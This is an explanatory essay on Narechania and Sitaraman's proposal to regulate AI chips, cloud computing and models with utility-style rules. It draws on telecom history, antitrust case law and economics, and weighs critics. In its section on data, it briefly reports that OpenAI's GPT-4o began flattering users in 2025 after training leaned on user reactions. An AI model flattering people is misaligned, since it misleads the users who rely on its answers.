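# Narechania and Sitaraman on nondiscrimination, interoperability and utility-style regulation of AI

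## The telecommunications rules the proposal draws on

Law professors Tejas Narechania, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ganesh Sitaraman, of Vanderbilt University, argue that governments should regulate parts of the artificial intelligence industry with rules long used for railroads, telephone companies and other utilities. They outlined the idea in a policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and developed it at length in a law review article, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

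Both works divide the AI supply chain, or "AI stack", into four layers. The hardware layer is the chips that do the calculations. The cloud computing layer is the servers, storage and network connections that other firms rent to hold their data and run their software. The model layer includes the training data, the models and two ways of reaching them. Developers can download a model from a hub, or their software can use an API (application programming interface) to send requests to a model that stays on its owner's systems. The application layer is the products people use. In the authors' example from 2023, someone who typed a question into ChatGPT was using an application that called on the model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

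A few firms dominate the lower layers, and some of them also sell applications, so they supply their own competitors. Railroads and telephone companies were often in the same position, and the rules that Narechania and Sitaraman want to borrow were developed for those industries.

### How common carriage works

A common carrier is a business that must serve all comers on just and reasonable terms. In *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), Sitaraman counts wharves, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and horseshoeing blacksmiths among the businesses that American lawmakers once governed on these principles. Lawmakers chose these businesses by their resemblance to one another rather than by a checklist. The business usually sold a service that other businesses needed as an input, and competition was weak because, for example, switching costs were high or one firm could serve the market most cheaply.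 Sitaraman, Morgan Ricks, Shelley Welton and Lev Menand gathered this scattered law into a casebook, *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* (2022), and they call the field NPU law, after its title. The 2024 article takes most of its definitions of the regulatory tools from that book.

The basic obligation is the duty to serve. A railroad cannot turn away a shipper because it dislikes the shipper or competes with it. That duty does little to protect shippers if the carrier can charge any price, so carriers historically had to file their prices in a public document, the tariff, and charge those prices. Narechania and Sitaraman treat equal pricing as inseparable from open access because a firm could otherwise keep a rival out by quoting it a prohibitive price.

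The Communications Act of 1934, which put interstate telephone companies under the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), forbids only "unjust" discrimination. A carrier may charge more for a connection that costs more to provide, but it must offer the same terms to customers who want the same service in the same circumstances. Applying the rule therefore depends largely on whether two customers are alike, and a regulator has to examine the carrier's business to find out.

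Equal treatment does not by itself keep prices down, since a monopolist can overcharge everybody equally. In some industries regulators have therefore set the rates as well. The traditional method starts from the revenue that a firm may collect in a year:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (rate of return × invested capital)

A telephone company might have operating costs of $40 million and $200 million invested in lines and exchanges. If the regulator allows a return of 8%, the company may earn $16 million on its capital and collect $56 million in all. The regulator then approves prices that should bring in that sum. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that this method gives a firm a reason to overbuild if its permitted rate of return exceeds what it pays for capital. Another $50 million of equipment, useful or not, would let this company earn an extra $4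 million a year.

Prices under such a scheme need not follow the cost of serving each customer. Rural customers usually cost more to serve than urban ones, so regulators who wanted everyone connected averaged the two costs when setting prices. Sitaraman and Narechania explain in the brief that regulators also restricted entry, because newcomers would otherwise have sought the cheaper urban customers and left the expensive rural ones.

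### Carriers that compete with their customers

Some railroads owned coal mines and also hauled coal for rival mines, which gave them a strong reason to give their own coal better cars and rates. In the Hepburn Act of 1906, Congress barred railroads from carrying any goods in which they had a stake, except timber. Narechania and Sitaraman like this approach, called structural separation, because it is easy to enforce. A regulator only has to show that a company is in the forbidden business and doesn't need to audit how it treats each shipper. In 1909, however, the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly enough that a railroad could generally keep carrying the coal of a company whose shares it owned.

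The FCC faced the same conflict when telephone companies began to sell data processing. Rival computer firms needed telephone lines to reach their customers, and AT&T and the other carriers owned the lines. Rate regulation made the conflict worse because carriers could shift computing costs onto telephone subscribers. If the telephone company in the example above books $5 million of computing costs as telephone costs, its allowed revenue rises from $56 million to $61 million, and subscribers pay the extra $5 million.

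In three proceedings called the Computer Inquiries, the FCC tried different ways of regulating carriers that also sold data processing. In the first, decided in 1971, it required carriers to run data processing through a separate subsidiary with its own books, staff and equipment. In the second, decided in 1980, it distinguished "basic" service, the plain transmission of information, from "enhanced" service, which adds computer processing. Only basic service remained common carriage. AT&T had to sell enhanced services through a separate subsidiary, which had to obtain transmission on the same terms as its rivals. In 1986 the FCC moved from separate subsidiaries towards firewalls. A carrier could run both businesses in the same firm if it gave rivals comparable connections, kept separate accounts and limited its use of customer information. Firewalls require less duplication of staff and equipment,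 but they are harder to supervise because the regulator has to monitor conduct inside a single firm.

Congress kept the distinction between basic and enhanced service in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, but renamed the categories "telecommunications service" and "information service". Later, whether network neutrality rules survived depended on that distinction.

### Lock-in, and the fight over the line to the home

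Congress addressed a different obstacle in 1996, when it opened local telephone markets to competition. A telephone that reaches only a small new company's customers is of little use, so an incumbent could keep out an entrant by refusing to connect calls. Congress required carriers to interconnect, which let customers choose any provider and still reach everybody. It also required incumbents to lease parts of their networks to entrants. Under the 1996 Act's number portability rule, customers could keep their numbers when they switched providers. Without portability, people stay with a provider they dislike because changing their number means telling everyone they know.

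Cable companies largely escaped this regime. By the late 1990s they were selling fast internet access over their own lines, generally bundled with an internet provider they owned or had chosen. Independent providers asked regulators for open access to those lines, modeled on telephone service. Once again, a firm controlled the only good route to the customer and competed with others who needed it. In 2002 the FCC classified cable internet access as an information service, which put it outside common carriage. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2005 in *Brand X*, as Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* recounts. By then, the campaign to make cable companies share their lines was more or less over.

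The network neutrality rule that replaced it was less demanding. A broadband company did not have to share its lines with competitors and could sell internet access as it pleased, but it could not block or disfavour the websites and applications carried over those lines. Narechania and Sitaraman trace the logic to Tim Wu, the Columbia law professor who popularised the term. Wu thought there might be good reasons for one firm to own the line and provide the internet service, so he preferred a nondiscrimination rule to separating the two businesses as a way to protect innovation downstream.

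### What the rules did to prices and investment

Number portability is the easiest of these rules to study, since it took effect on a known date and changed one thing. In theory, it could raise or lower prices. A firm with locked-in customers can overcharge them, but also has a reason to cut prices for new customers whom it can overcharge later.

Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, studied toll-free 800 numbers in the United States, where firms charged old and new customers the same price. AT&T and MCI cut their prices when customers became able to keep these numbers on switching carriers in 1993, and cut them most on large contracts. American mobile numbers became portable in 2003. Park (2011), in *The economic impact of wireless number portability*, found that average prices fell in response by $0.19 a month (0.97%) on the plans with the fewest minutes,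 by $3.64 (4.84%) on medium plans and by $10.29 (6.81%) on high-volume plans. These figures imply that the smallest plans cost about $20 a month, so light users saved very little.

Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2016), in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, also found a fall in average prices in Europe, using quarterly data from 47 operators in 15 countries between 1999 and 2006. But the effect depends heavily on how portability is implemented. Lyons (2006), in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability*, compared countries over time and found lower prices and more switching where transfers were quick, for instance under five days, but not where they were slow.

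Lower prices do not guarantee more competitors, either. In *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs*, Shi, Chiang and Rhee argued that portability may speed up concentration instead of helping small firms grow. Chen, Shah and Zhu (2025) found some support for this in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, since the larger carriers in their American data cut prices more aggressively than the smaller ones.

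Compulsory sharing is more contested, because a company that must lease its network to rivals may have less reason to build one. Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, tested this on more than 70 European fixed-line operators in 20 countries over ten years. They found that access regulation lowered investment, both by individual operators and across the industry. They had to account for causation in the other direction as well, since regulators tended to grant more access where incumbents had already invested more. Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven (2015), in *Unbundling the Incumbent*, studied local areas of the United Kingdom, where entrants could lease the incumbent's lines and install their own equipment. Entry raised broadband take-up only in the early years but continued to improve service quality. Both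 findings can be true, because an entrant may well improve service over a leased line while neither firm is quick to build new lines.

### Narechania's telecommunications work

Narechania worked on these disputes before he wrote about AI. In January 2014 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, struck down most of the FCC's first neutrality rules because the agency had imposed common carriage on companies it had not classified as common carriers. Narechania and Wu proposed a way around this problem in "Sender Side Transmission Rules for the Internet", published in the *Federal Communications Law Journal* (2014). They reasoned that opening a web page involves two transmissions, the subscriber's request and the website's response. The FCC could classify the carriage of the response as a telecommunications service, and forbid discrimination among the websites that send responses, without reversing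 its 2002 decision about the service that subscribers buy. They filed the proposal with the agency in April 2014. In 2015 the FCC went further and reclassified the whole service.

While the FCC was still working on those rules, Narechania also published *Network Nepotism and the Market for Content Delivery* (2014), an essay on the version the agency had proposed that summer. "Nepotism" refers to a carrier's favouritism towards its own affiliates, which Narechania and Sitaraman call self-preferencing in their work on AI.

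When the FCC reclassified broadband in 2015, it declined to regulate rates. In "Convergence and a Case for Broadband Rate Regulation" (2022), Narechania argued that policymakers had relied on competition between cable and telephone networks to hold prices down, that this competition had failed to appear in many places, and that regulators should reconsider price controls there.

### Network neutrality after January 2025

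The federal rules no longer exist. Under the Communications Act, the FCC can impose common carriage on a telecommunications service but has little power over an information service, and for twenty years it repeatedly changed how it classified broadband. According to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025), the agency classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, as an information service in 2017, and as a telecommunications service again in April 2024. The D.C. Circuit upheld the 2015 and 2017 changes under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

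The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in June 2024, in *Loper Bright*. On 2 January 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute independently and struck down the 2024 rules. It held that broadband is an information service because providers offer customers "a capability" to retrieve and use information. *Brand X* had reached the same classification, but the Sixth Circuit did not consider itself bound by that decision because it concerned a different FCC order.

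Narechania and Sitaraman left open whether the tools they propose should come from new statutes, from judges or from agencies acting under existing law. The Congressional Research Service expects new agency orders to be open to challenge even when they rest on legal theories that courts accepted before, so an agency that tried to extend an old statute to cloud computing or AI models would have a weak legal case.

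The groups that had defended the rules in court chose not to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. On 8 August 2025, four of them announced in Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) that they would look for other federal and state remedies. Andrew Jay Schwartzman of the Benton Institute, one of the four groups, said the ruling conflicted with those of two other appeals courts and that he expected to take the issue to the Supreme Court in a future case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025).

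That left neutrality rules to the states, several of which have their own laws. Appeals courts have held that the FCC cannot override state rules in a field where it has no authority itself. In September 2026, however, a cable industry group was arguing that the agency can still stop states from regulating broadband rates (Law360, *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*). The Trump administration has meanwhile required states that take federal broadband grants to stop enforcing neutrality rules and any rules that influence the price of internet access. California, whose 2018 law is the strongest in the country, stood to receive $1.4 billion to connect some 270,000 people (Johnson 2026, *California is poised to get $1.4 billion for broadband*). The restriction would last 14 years, according to Dayen's *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (2026).

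California accepted the federal broadband money on 3 November 2026 but disputed the condition attached to it. In *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, Johnson (2026) cites an estimate by the advocacy group Public Knowledge that compliance could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040. The state's utilities commission wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. Two days later, in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, Neenan (2026) reported that the administration was giving the objection little weight.

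## The argument that AI needs utility rules, 2022 to 2024

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (*Iowa Law Review*, 2022), Narechania first argued that AI might need rules like those for railroads and telephones. The article appeared some months before ChatGPT. He concluded that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies, particularly those that are expensive to develop and that improve as more people use them. In such markets, he argued, public regulation usually works better than competition. His concerns included intrusive data collection and biased results as well as high prices.

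### Can one firm supply AI more cheaply than two?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply everything customers want more cheaply than several firms could. If C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q, the condition for two firms is:

C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

Narechania thought machine learning could meet this condition because training a model is expensive and answering one more query is cheap. The average cost of a query therefore keeps falling as use grows.

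Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving every user costs another $1 billion. One firm can supply the market for $2 billion. Two firms that split the users must each train a model, so together they spend $3 billion. The second firm also has a reason to stay out, because if both sell the same product, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of serving users and neither recovers what it spent on training.

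If serving users costs $20 billion instead, one firm spends $21 billion and two spend $22 billion between them. One firm is still cheaper, but the second adds less than 5% to the total, and customers might be willing to pay that for a choice of supplier.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib argue that AI is closer to the second case. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, put the cost of serving ChatGPT's users at perhaps $5 billion, and note that OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. On those figures, a second firm would raise the industry's costs by about 17%, which looks affordable. But the result depends on what counts as a fixed cost. Developers also pay for research and failed experiments before they have anything to sell, and Goldstein and Salib attribute the leading companies'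 losses mainly to research and growth. Adding the cost of research and failed experiments to the $1 billion would move AI back towards the first case.

They also argue that the cost of catching up falls quickly. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so a rival could match a $1 billion model for $125 million two years later. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics pointed out that this figure excluded the cost of the research behind the method. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excluded research too, and that others can now use DeepSeek's published method. Falling costs make it much easier to enter the market just behind the leaders, but a firm that wants to sell the best model still has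 to match the leaders' current spending.

Narechania had conceded some of this in 2022. He wrote that software costs little to develop compared with a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicating it wastes less. He also expected some rivals to coexist by offering different services, such as one music service that recommends songs by genre and another that recommends them by lyrics.

Few industries pass the strict test for natural monopoly. McNish (2026) complains in the *Vermont Law Review* that the concept has become "a unicorn", and proposes a five-part test to make it usable again. Narechania and Sitaraman relied less on the concept in 2024, when they wrote mostly about oligopoly. TalksOnLaw's *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, a summary of a later interview with Narechania, uses the phrase "natural monopoly or natural oligopoly".

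### The data loop

Narechania's second reason for expecting concentration was data. The owner of the first application in a market learns what real customers ask and how they respond before any competitor does, and can use this to improve later answers. Better answers attract more customers, who supply more data, so a small early lead could become too large to overcome.

This argument no longer holds up well for general-purpose models. Goldstein and Salib point out that since late 2024 developers have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning. The model repeatedly tries to solve problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers therefore need good problems and simulated environments more than they need records of conversations. Relying too heavily on users' reactions in training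 can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when GPT-4o began to flatter people. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), in the *Albany Law Journal of Science and Technology*, likewise argues that regulators' worries about data in generative AI are overstated.

The loop is more plausible where data is scarce. An extra thousand scans help a diagnostic program far more if it was trained on two thousand than if it was trained on ten million, because its error rate cannot fall below zero. Narechania and Sitaraman's example of cancer software whose owner controls the underlying patient data is therefore more convincing than a chatbot would be. User data might also become important again for general models if they have to learn jobs such as an electrician's by watching people work, a possibility that Goldstein and Salib leave open.

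### Chips and cloud computing, then and now

The 2024 article's evidence of concentration is mostly from 2021 to 2023. Narechania and Sitaraman reported that Nvidia had 80–95% of the market for the graphics processors used in AI. TSMC made 58.5% of the chips produced under contract in 2022, and its nearest rival, Samsung, made 15.8%. Both depended on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the smallest chips. These machines cost up to $200 million each. In cloud computing, Amazon had 30–40% of the market, Microsoft had about 20%, and Google was third.

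Firms in these positions can choose whom to supply when supplies are short. During the chip shortage of 2021, TSMC gave Apple's orders priority over chips for personal computers and networking equipment. Apple had reportedly already taken all of TSMC's capacity for its most advanced chips. Narechania and Sitaraman also cite a 2023 report that Nvidia preferred not to allocate many chips to companies trying to compete with it. The Nvidia report, if accurate, is more troubling than TSMC's treatment of Apple, because Apple buys in enormous volumes and even a common carrier may treat customers differently when their circumstances differ.

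Narechania and Sitaraman's main concern about cloud computing is lock-in. A customer that leaves may have to rewrite software, hire people who know the new system and pay an "egress fee" to take its data out. Some businesses said even a 20% discount would not persuade them to move. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated in 2021 that the fifty largest public software companies could add about $100 billion to their market value by running their own data centres instead of renting. Narechania and Sitaraman say such companies tend to keep renting because switching is costly and difficult.

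Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated since then. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies, called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres, use much of that capacity themselves, so the figure is not their share of the rental market. Ownership of data centre capacity as a whole is less concentrated. Synergy Research figures reported by CIO Dive imply that hyperscalers had about 44% of it in early 2025, and the firm expects their share to exceed 60% by 2030.

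OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from hyperscalers and other cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Some of those suppliers also sell their own models, which is the conflict of interest that Narechania and Sitaraman worry about. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI uses 10–15% of the world's AI computing power and that the top five developers together probably use less than half.

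Nvidia now faces a serious rival in Google. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* credits Google with about a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, three quarters of it on chips that Google designed. The other hyperscalers still rely mainly on Nvidia, but they have some bargaining power, since Epoch AI estimates that four or five customers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A small company that needs chips has no such leverage. Google's success weakens the case against Nvidia, but it also leaves more of the supply chain inside one firm, which is a further reason to watch integrated companies.

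### Why not leave it to antitrust law?

Antitrust law already bars firms from abusing monopoly power. Narechania and Sitaraman want to keep enforcing it, but they think the Supreme Court has made the relevant claims too hard to win.

One such claim is predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost to drive out rivals and then raises its prices. Under *Brooke Group* (1993), the plaintiff must show that the firm was likely to recover its losses. That would be hard to prove in AI, because a developer losing money on cheap access may be investing in growth.

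*linkLine* (2009) concerned a price squeeze. AT&T charged independent internet providers a high wholesale price for its lines and sold its own internet service to the public cheaply, which left the independents little or no margin. The Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them wholesale, so it had no duty to offer terms that let them compete. The same reasoning would protect a model developer that charged outside application makers more than its own product teams.

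A company that cannot get access at all might turn to the essential-facilities doctrine. A federal appeals court set out the usual test in 1983, in MCI's case against AT&T. The plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor cannot practicably duplicate it, that the monopolist has refused access, and that providing access is feasible. Narechania and Sitaraman think that cloud infrastructure, data and models could all qualify, since most businesses cannot afford to build their own. But the test fits an oligopoly poorly. Several firms now sell each of these things, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that any one of them is a monopolist.

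The Supreme Court has never adopted the doctrine. In *Trinko* (2004), a customer of one of Verizon's rivals complained that Verizon had given the rival poor access to its telephone network. The Court rejected the claim and warned that forced sharing may discourage firms from investing. It also gave weight to telecommunications regulators' existing supervision of Verizon's conduct. No regulator supervises AI companies in this way, so a court might decide that *Trinko* doesn't apply to them, but *linkLine* gives little reason to expect that.

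The authors also have practical objections. Enforcers must sue one company at a time, and a market may become impossible to reopen before a case ends. A business that depends on a cloud provider may be afraid to sue it. Agencies also know more about technology than judges do and can revise their rules more easily. But companies challenge agency rules in court too, as they did with the network neutrality rules, which reduces that last advantage.

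### Speed and innovation

Many people object that AI changes too fast to regulate. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that products change quickly but the structure of the supply chain does not. They invoke the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's 1980 work on the control of technology. Early on, governments know too little about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they understand it, the industry is strong enough to resist. Narechania and Sitaraman would rather act early and leave doubtful questions open. For example, they were not ready to stop cloud companies from making chips, because that integration might prove useful.

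So far, Narechania and Sitaraman have been right about the lower layers, where the same few firms still lead, but less right about models. Within months of the article's publication, reinforcement learning and DeepSeek had changed what developers needed and how much it cost others to follow them. A 2024 rule requiring firms to share user data would have covered a resource that soon mattered less.

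Narechania and Sitaraman also deny that regulation would slow innovation. An integrated firm can copy an application that runs on its service, or favour its own version, and investors who expect this will not fund the independent one. Economists have modelled these "kill zones" around dominant platforms. Narechania and Sitaraman cite the early internet as a counterexample, because rules kept the owners of the lines from controlling the businesses that used them.

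Goldstein and Salib draw the opposite lesson from the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. On this account, innovation peaks when firms face enough competition to push them forward but can still profit from what they invent. Goldstein and Salib think that about four leading developers, with cheap imitators a few months behind, may be close to ideal. Because experts disagree about which research will succeed, Goldstein and Salib want many companies to choose their own approaches without a government setting prices and quality.

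This is a good argument against treating a model developer like an electric company. It is weaker against other utility rules, because Goldstein and Salib take utility regulation to mean one dominant firm under government control, and a duty to treat customers alike can apply to four firms as easily as to one. However, Grajek and Röller found that access rules lowered telecommunications investment, which is a reason to expect cloud companies to build somewhat less if they must serve their rivals.

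### Do open models supply the missing competition?

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. In 2024, Narechania and Sitaraman gave several reasons to doubt that free models would prevent a monopoly. "Open" models often come with conditions, such as Meta's requirement that anyone using Llama 3.1 in products with more than 700 million users get its permission. Large applications still need chips and cloud services. And dominant firms can use openness for their own ends, as Google did when it gave away Android and ended up sharing the mobile market with Apple.

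Open models have since become far more competitive than this suggested. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen have often been within about six months of the leading models, by Goldstein and Salib's account. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

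Closed models have become cheaper too. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for its o3 model in 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, which it released that August. Turnover among the leading developers is better evidence of competition than falling prices, since even a monopolist may cut its price when its costs fall. Goldstein and Salib say that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model within two or three years. Newcomers overtook Google even though it had the money, the computers and the key invention in 2017.

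After DeepSeek's breakthrough, Sitaraman acknowledged in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the model layer was "more competitive" than chips and cloud computing, which he described as monopolies or oligopolies. He noted, however, that even the newer model firms had enormous resources. Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud look more concentrated than models, though they expect new chipmakers to try to enter the market.

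Free models do little about that concentration, because running them takes computing power. Goodman (2026) makes this point in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, a response to Meta's chief executive, who had promised to spread powerful AI widely while leaving the allocation of computing power to companies like his own. She proposes nondiscrimination and common carrier duties for computing instead. Amazon illustrates her point about free models, since it can give Ergo away and still earn money from customers who run it on Amazon's servers.

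The case for utility rules is strongest for cloud computing, where a few firms supply their own competitors and customers find it hard to leave. It also applies to advanced chips, although Google's designs have made Nvidia's position less secure. For general-purpose models, the natural monopoly argument is weak, but there is still a narrower worry that a developer will favour its own applications over those of its customers. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave this kind of vertical integration out of their analysis. Having several models to choose from does little to help a company whose customers want a particular one, as the coding start-up Windsurf found when Anthropic restricted its access to Claude in 2025.

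## The rules proposed for chips, cloud and models, 2023 and 2024

In the last part of their 2024 article, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest where in the AI stack each utility rule might apply. They don't draft the rules, so many of the practical difficulties only appear when one works out what a regulator would have to do.

### Equal service and open access

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that governments could require the companies that design and make advanced chips to serve customers equally, at least until the shortage eases. But equal service is hard to define in a shortage. Suppose customers order 200,000 chips and a factory can make 100,000. If the rule gives each customer half of its order, every customer has a reason to order twice what it needs. If the factory fills orders as they arrive, companies that can afford to order years ahead could get all the chips.

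Cloud companies would have to serve every customer, with few exceptions, at uniform public prices. They already publish list prices, but their biggest customers negotiate discounts. Common carrier duties could still allow a discount for a three-year commitment if it reflected lower costs, but a discount given only because a customer threatened to leave would be harder to justify.

Publishing prices can also raise them where only a few firms compete. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing what individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices rose 15–20% within a year, probably because each firm could now see when another undercut it, so secret discounts stopped being worthwhile. Three large cloud companies might respond to published prices in the same way.

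The article extends the duty of equal access to stores of training data, both open and commercial, so that more developers could train models. The duty seems to cover only data that somebody already sells or gives away. It would not apply to the cancer-software company in the article's example, which does not share its patient data, and a data seller could avoid it by no longer selling.

Model developers would have to treat all the application makers who use their APIs equally. This would cover more than price, because a developer can also give its own applications early access to a better version. A model's answers can also favour its owner's products. In an example from both works, someone asks Microsoft's search engine, Bing, what to do at the weekend, and it suggests playing *Call of Duty*, a video game that Microsoft owns.

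Some refusals to serve are easier to justify than others. In 2023 Microsoft reportedly threatened to cut off rival search companies that licensed its search data and used it to train their own AI. A railroad could not refuse a shipper for competing with it, but a shipper could not use the railroad's service to build a rival railroad. A regulator would have to decide whether a customer who uses a service to copy it should get the same terms as other customers.

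### A price squeeze under each rule

Suppose a developer spends $4 to process a million tokens with its model and charges outside customers $10. If an application uses 2 million tokens per user each month, a rival that builds one on the model pays $20 per user in model fees. The developer's own application costs $8 per user to run and sells for $18. A rival that matches that price loses $2 per user each month, even before paying staff. After *linkLine*, the rival could expect little help from antitrust law.

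The developer may not gain from this. It makes $10 a month on each user of its own application and would make $12 on each user of the rival's. If the rival could keep its customers at a price above $20, the developer would earn more by letting it do so. The squeeze makes more sense if the developer wants the customers' data, plans to raise its price once rivals have left, or fears that a successful rival will switch to another model.

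A rule that everybody pays the posted price does very little here. The developer charges its own application team $10 per million tokens, like any other customer. The application team's accounts now show a loss of $2 per user and the model team's accounts show a profit of $12, so the company still makes $10 and the rival is no better off.

Telephone regulators have sometimes dealt with this through an imputation test. This is a price floor that treats the firm's retail business as if it had really paid the wholesale price:

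application price ≥ (wholesale price × tokens used) + other costs of the application

If the application has other costs of $3 per user, the developer must either raise the application's price to $23 or cut its wholesale price to $7.50 per million tokens. Either change ends the squeeze, but the first charges the developer's customers $5 more. The test also requires a lot of information. Some users consume far more tokens than others, and a company that includes the application in an office suite has no separate price to test. Imputation is not among the tools in the article, although an equal-price rule would probably need something like it.

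A regulator could instead set the wholesale price. At $5 per million tokens, the rival would pay $10 per user and could compete with an $18 application. But the right rate depends heavily on how the regulator treats the cost of training. If training cost $1 billion and the $4 covers only running the model, a developer that sells 500 trillion tokens over the model's life needs another $2 per million to recover that cost. If it sells half as many, it needs another $4 per million. The regulator would have to forecast sales before setting the price, and the model might be out of date by then. Narechania and Sitaraman list rate-setting among the available tools but don't propose a rate or a method for any AI service.

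Separating models from applications removes a model company's reason to squeeze rival application makers. Suppose a company charges rivals $20 per user for its model and sells its own application for $18. If it can no longer sell applications, that application's new owner must also pay the $20 fee and cannot keep selling at $18. All application makers then compete on the same terms. But separation does not force the model company to lower its fee, so customers who used to pay $18 might have to pay more than $20. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that a separated platform can still pick its customers or overcharge them, so they treat equal-access rules as a complement to separation.

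### Why the authors prefer separation

Narechania and Sitaraman say that nondiscrimination rules "may be second-best strategies" against self-preferencing because they are harder to enforce. In the example, a regulator that wanted to stop the squeeze would have to examine the developer's internal accounts, work out what the application really cost, and do it again whenever a price changed. If it waited for complaints, it would depend on companies that may be afraid to report their own supplier. Separation would avoid this work, but firewalls, which Narechania and Sitaraman do not include among their tools, would still require it.

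Narechania and Sitaraman see cloud computing as the main candidate for separation. They would treat computing power as a commodity, like electricity, that a cloud company sells for any use without running its own businesses in the layers above. They expect cloud companies would then put more effort into improving the cloud. Such a rule would split Google's cloud business from its Gemini models. It would not prevent the squeeze in the example if the developer rented its computers, because the model and the application both sit above the cloud layer.

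To apply the rule, regulators would also have to decide which services count as cloud infrastructure. A rented server clearly does and Google Docs is clearly an application, but cloud companies also sell databases and programming tools that fall in between. One of these is Amazon's DocumentDB, which Narechania and Sitaraman cite as an example of a cloud company appropriating the work of open-source developers, in this case MongoDB's. The FCC had to draw a similar line between basic and enhanced service. Regulators would also have to decide whether a cloud company may own part of a model developer, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. A similar question arose under the Hepburn Act, which the Supreme Court interpreted in 1909 as letting railroads keep their coal interests by owning shares.

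Narechania and Sitaraman leave open whether to separate chips from cloud computing. They compare a market with one dominant chip supplier, one where several independent suppliers sell to cloud companies, and one where several cloud companies make their own chips. Independent suppliers would give the most competition. But chips have to work closely with the other hardware in a data centre, so one company may do better by designing both. They warn that companies could use such technical arguments, honestly or not, to protect their profits.

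If regulators accept the arguments, Narechania and Sitaraman would let chips and cloud stay together but separate both from models and applications. They note that companies can design chips for the particular tasks their models perform. A company that had to give up its models would lose some of that advantage, which is a weakness of the compromise.

### Moving between clouds and models

Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to leave a supplier, which reduces the need to supervise how the supplier treats them. For example, a developer might want to train a model on one company's cloud and run it on another's.

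The article points to "Sky Computing", a design by the Berkeley computer scientists Stoica and Shenker (2021). In *From Cloud Computing to Sky Computing*, they argued that the barriers between clouds are "more economic than technical". In their design, a compatibility layer hides the differences between clouds so that the same program can run on any of them, and an intercloud layer sends each job to the cloud that suits it best. The design also calls for cloud companies to sign peering agreements to exchange data with each other on reciprocal terms.

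In a follow-up paper, *The Sky Above The Clouds* (2022), an "intercloud broker" chooses which cloud to use for each part of the work. In one example, the broker removes personal details from a dataset on Microsoft's cloud, trains a model on Google's to use Google's chips, and runs the model on Amazon's, where answering queries costs less. Even with egress fees, splitting work this way can be two to three times cheaper and faster than using one cloud.

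Yang, Wu and colleagues designed a broker of this kind, SkyPilot, in 2023 to let customers move their work without "imposing uniform and comprehensive standards" on cloud companies. If brokers can translate between clouds, a government has less reason to dictate technical standards and might achieve more by limiting the fees for leaving. Customers who rely on features that only one cloud offers would still struggle to move.

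For models, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API. An application built on an OpenAI model could then send the same requests to a Google model without much new code. In the price-squeeze example, a rival that switched to a good enough model at $6 per million tokens would cut its bill from $20 to $12 per user and could compete again.

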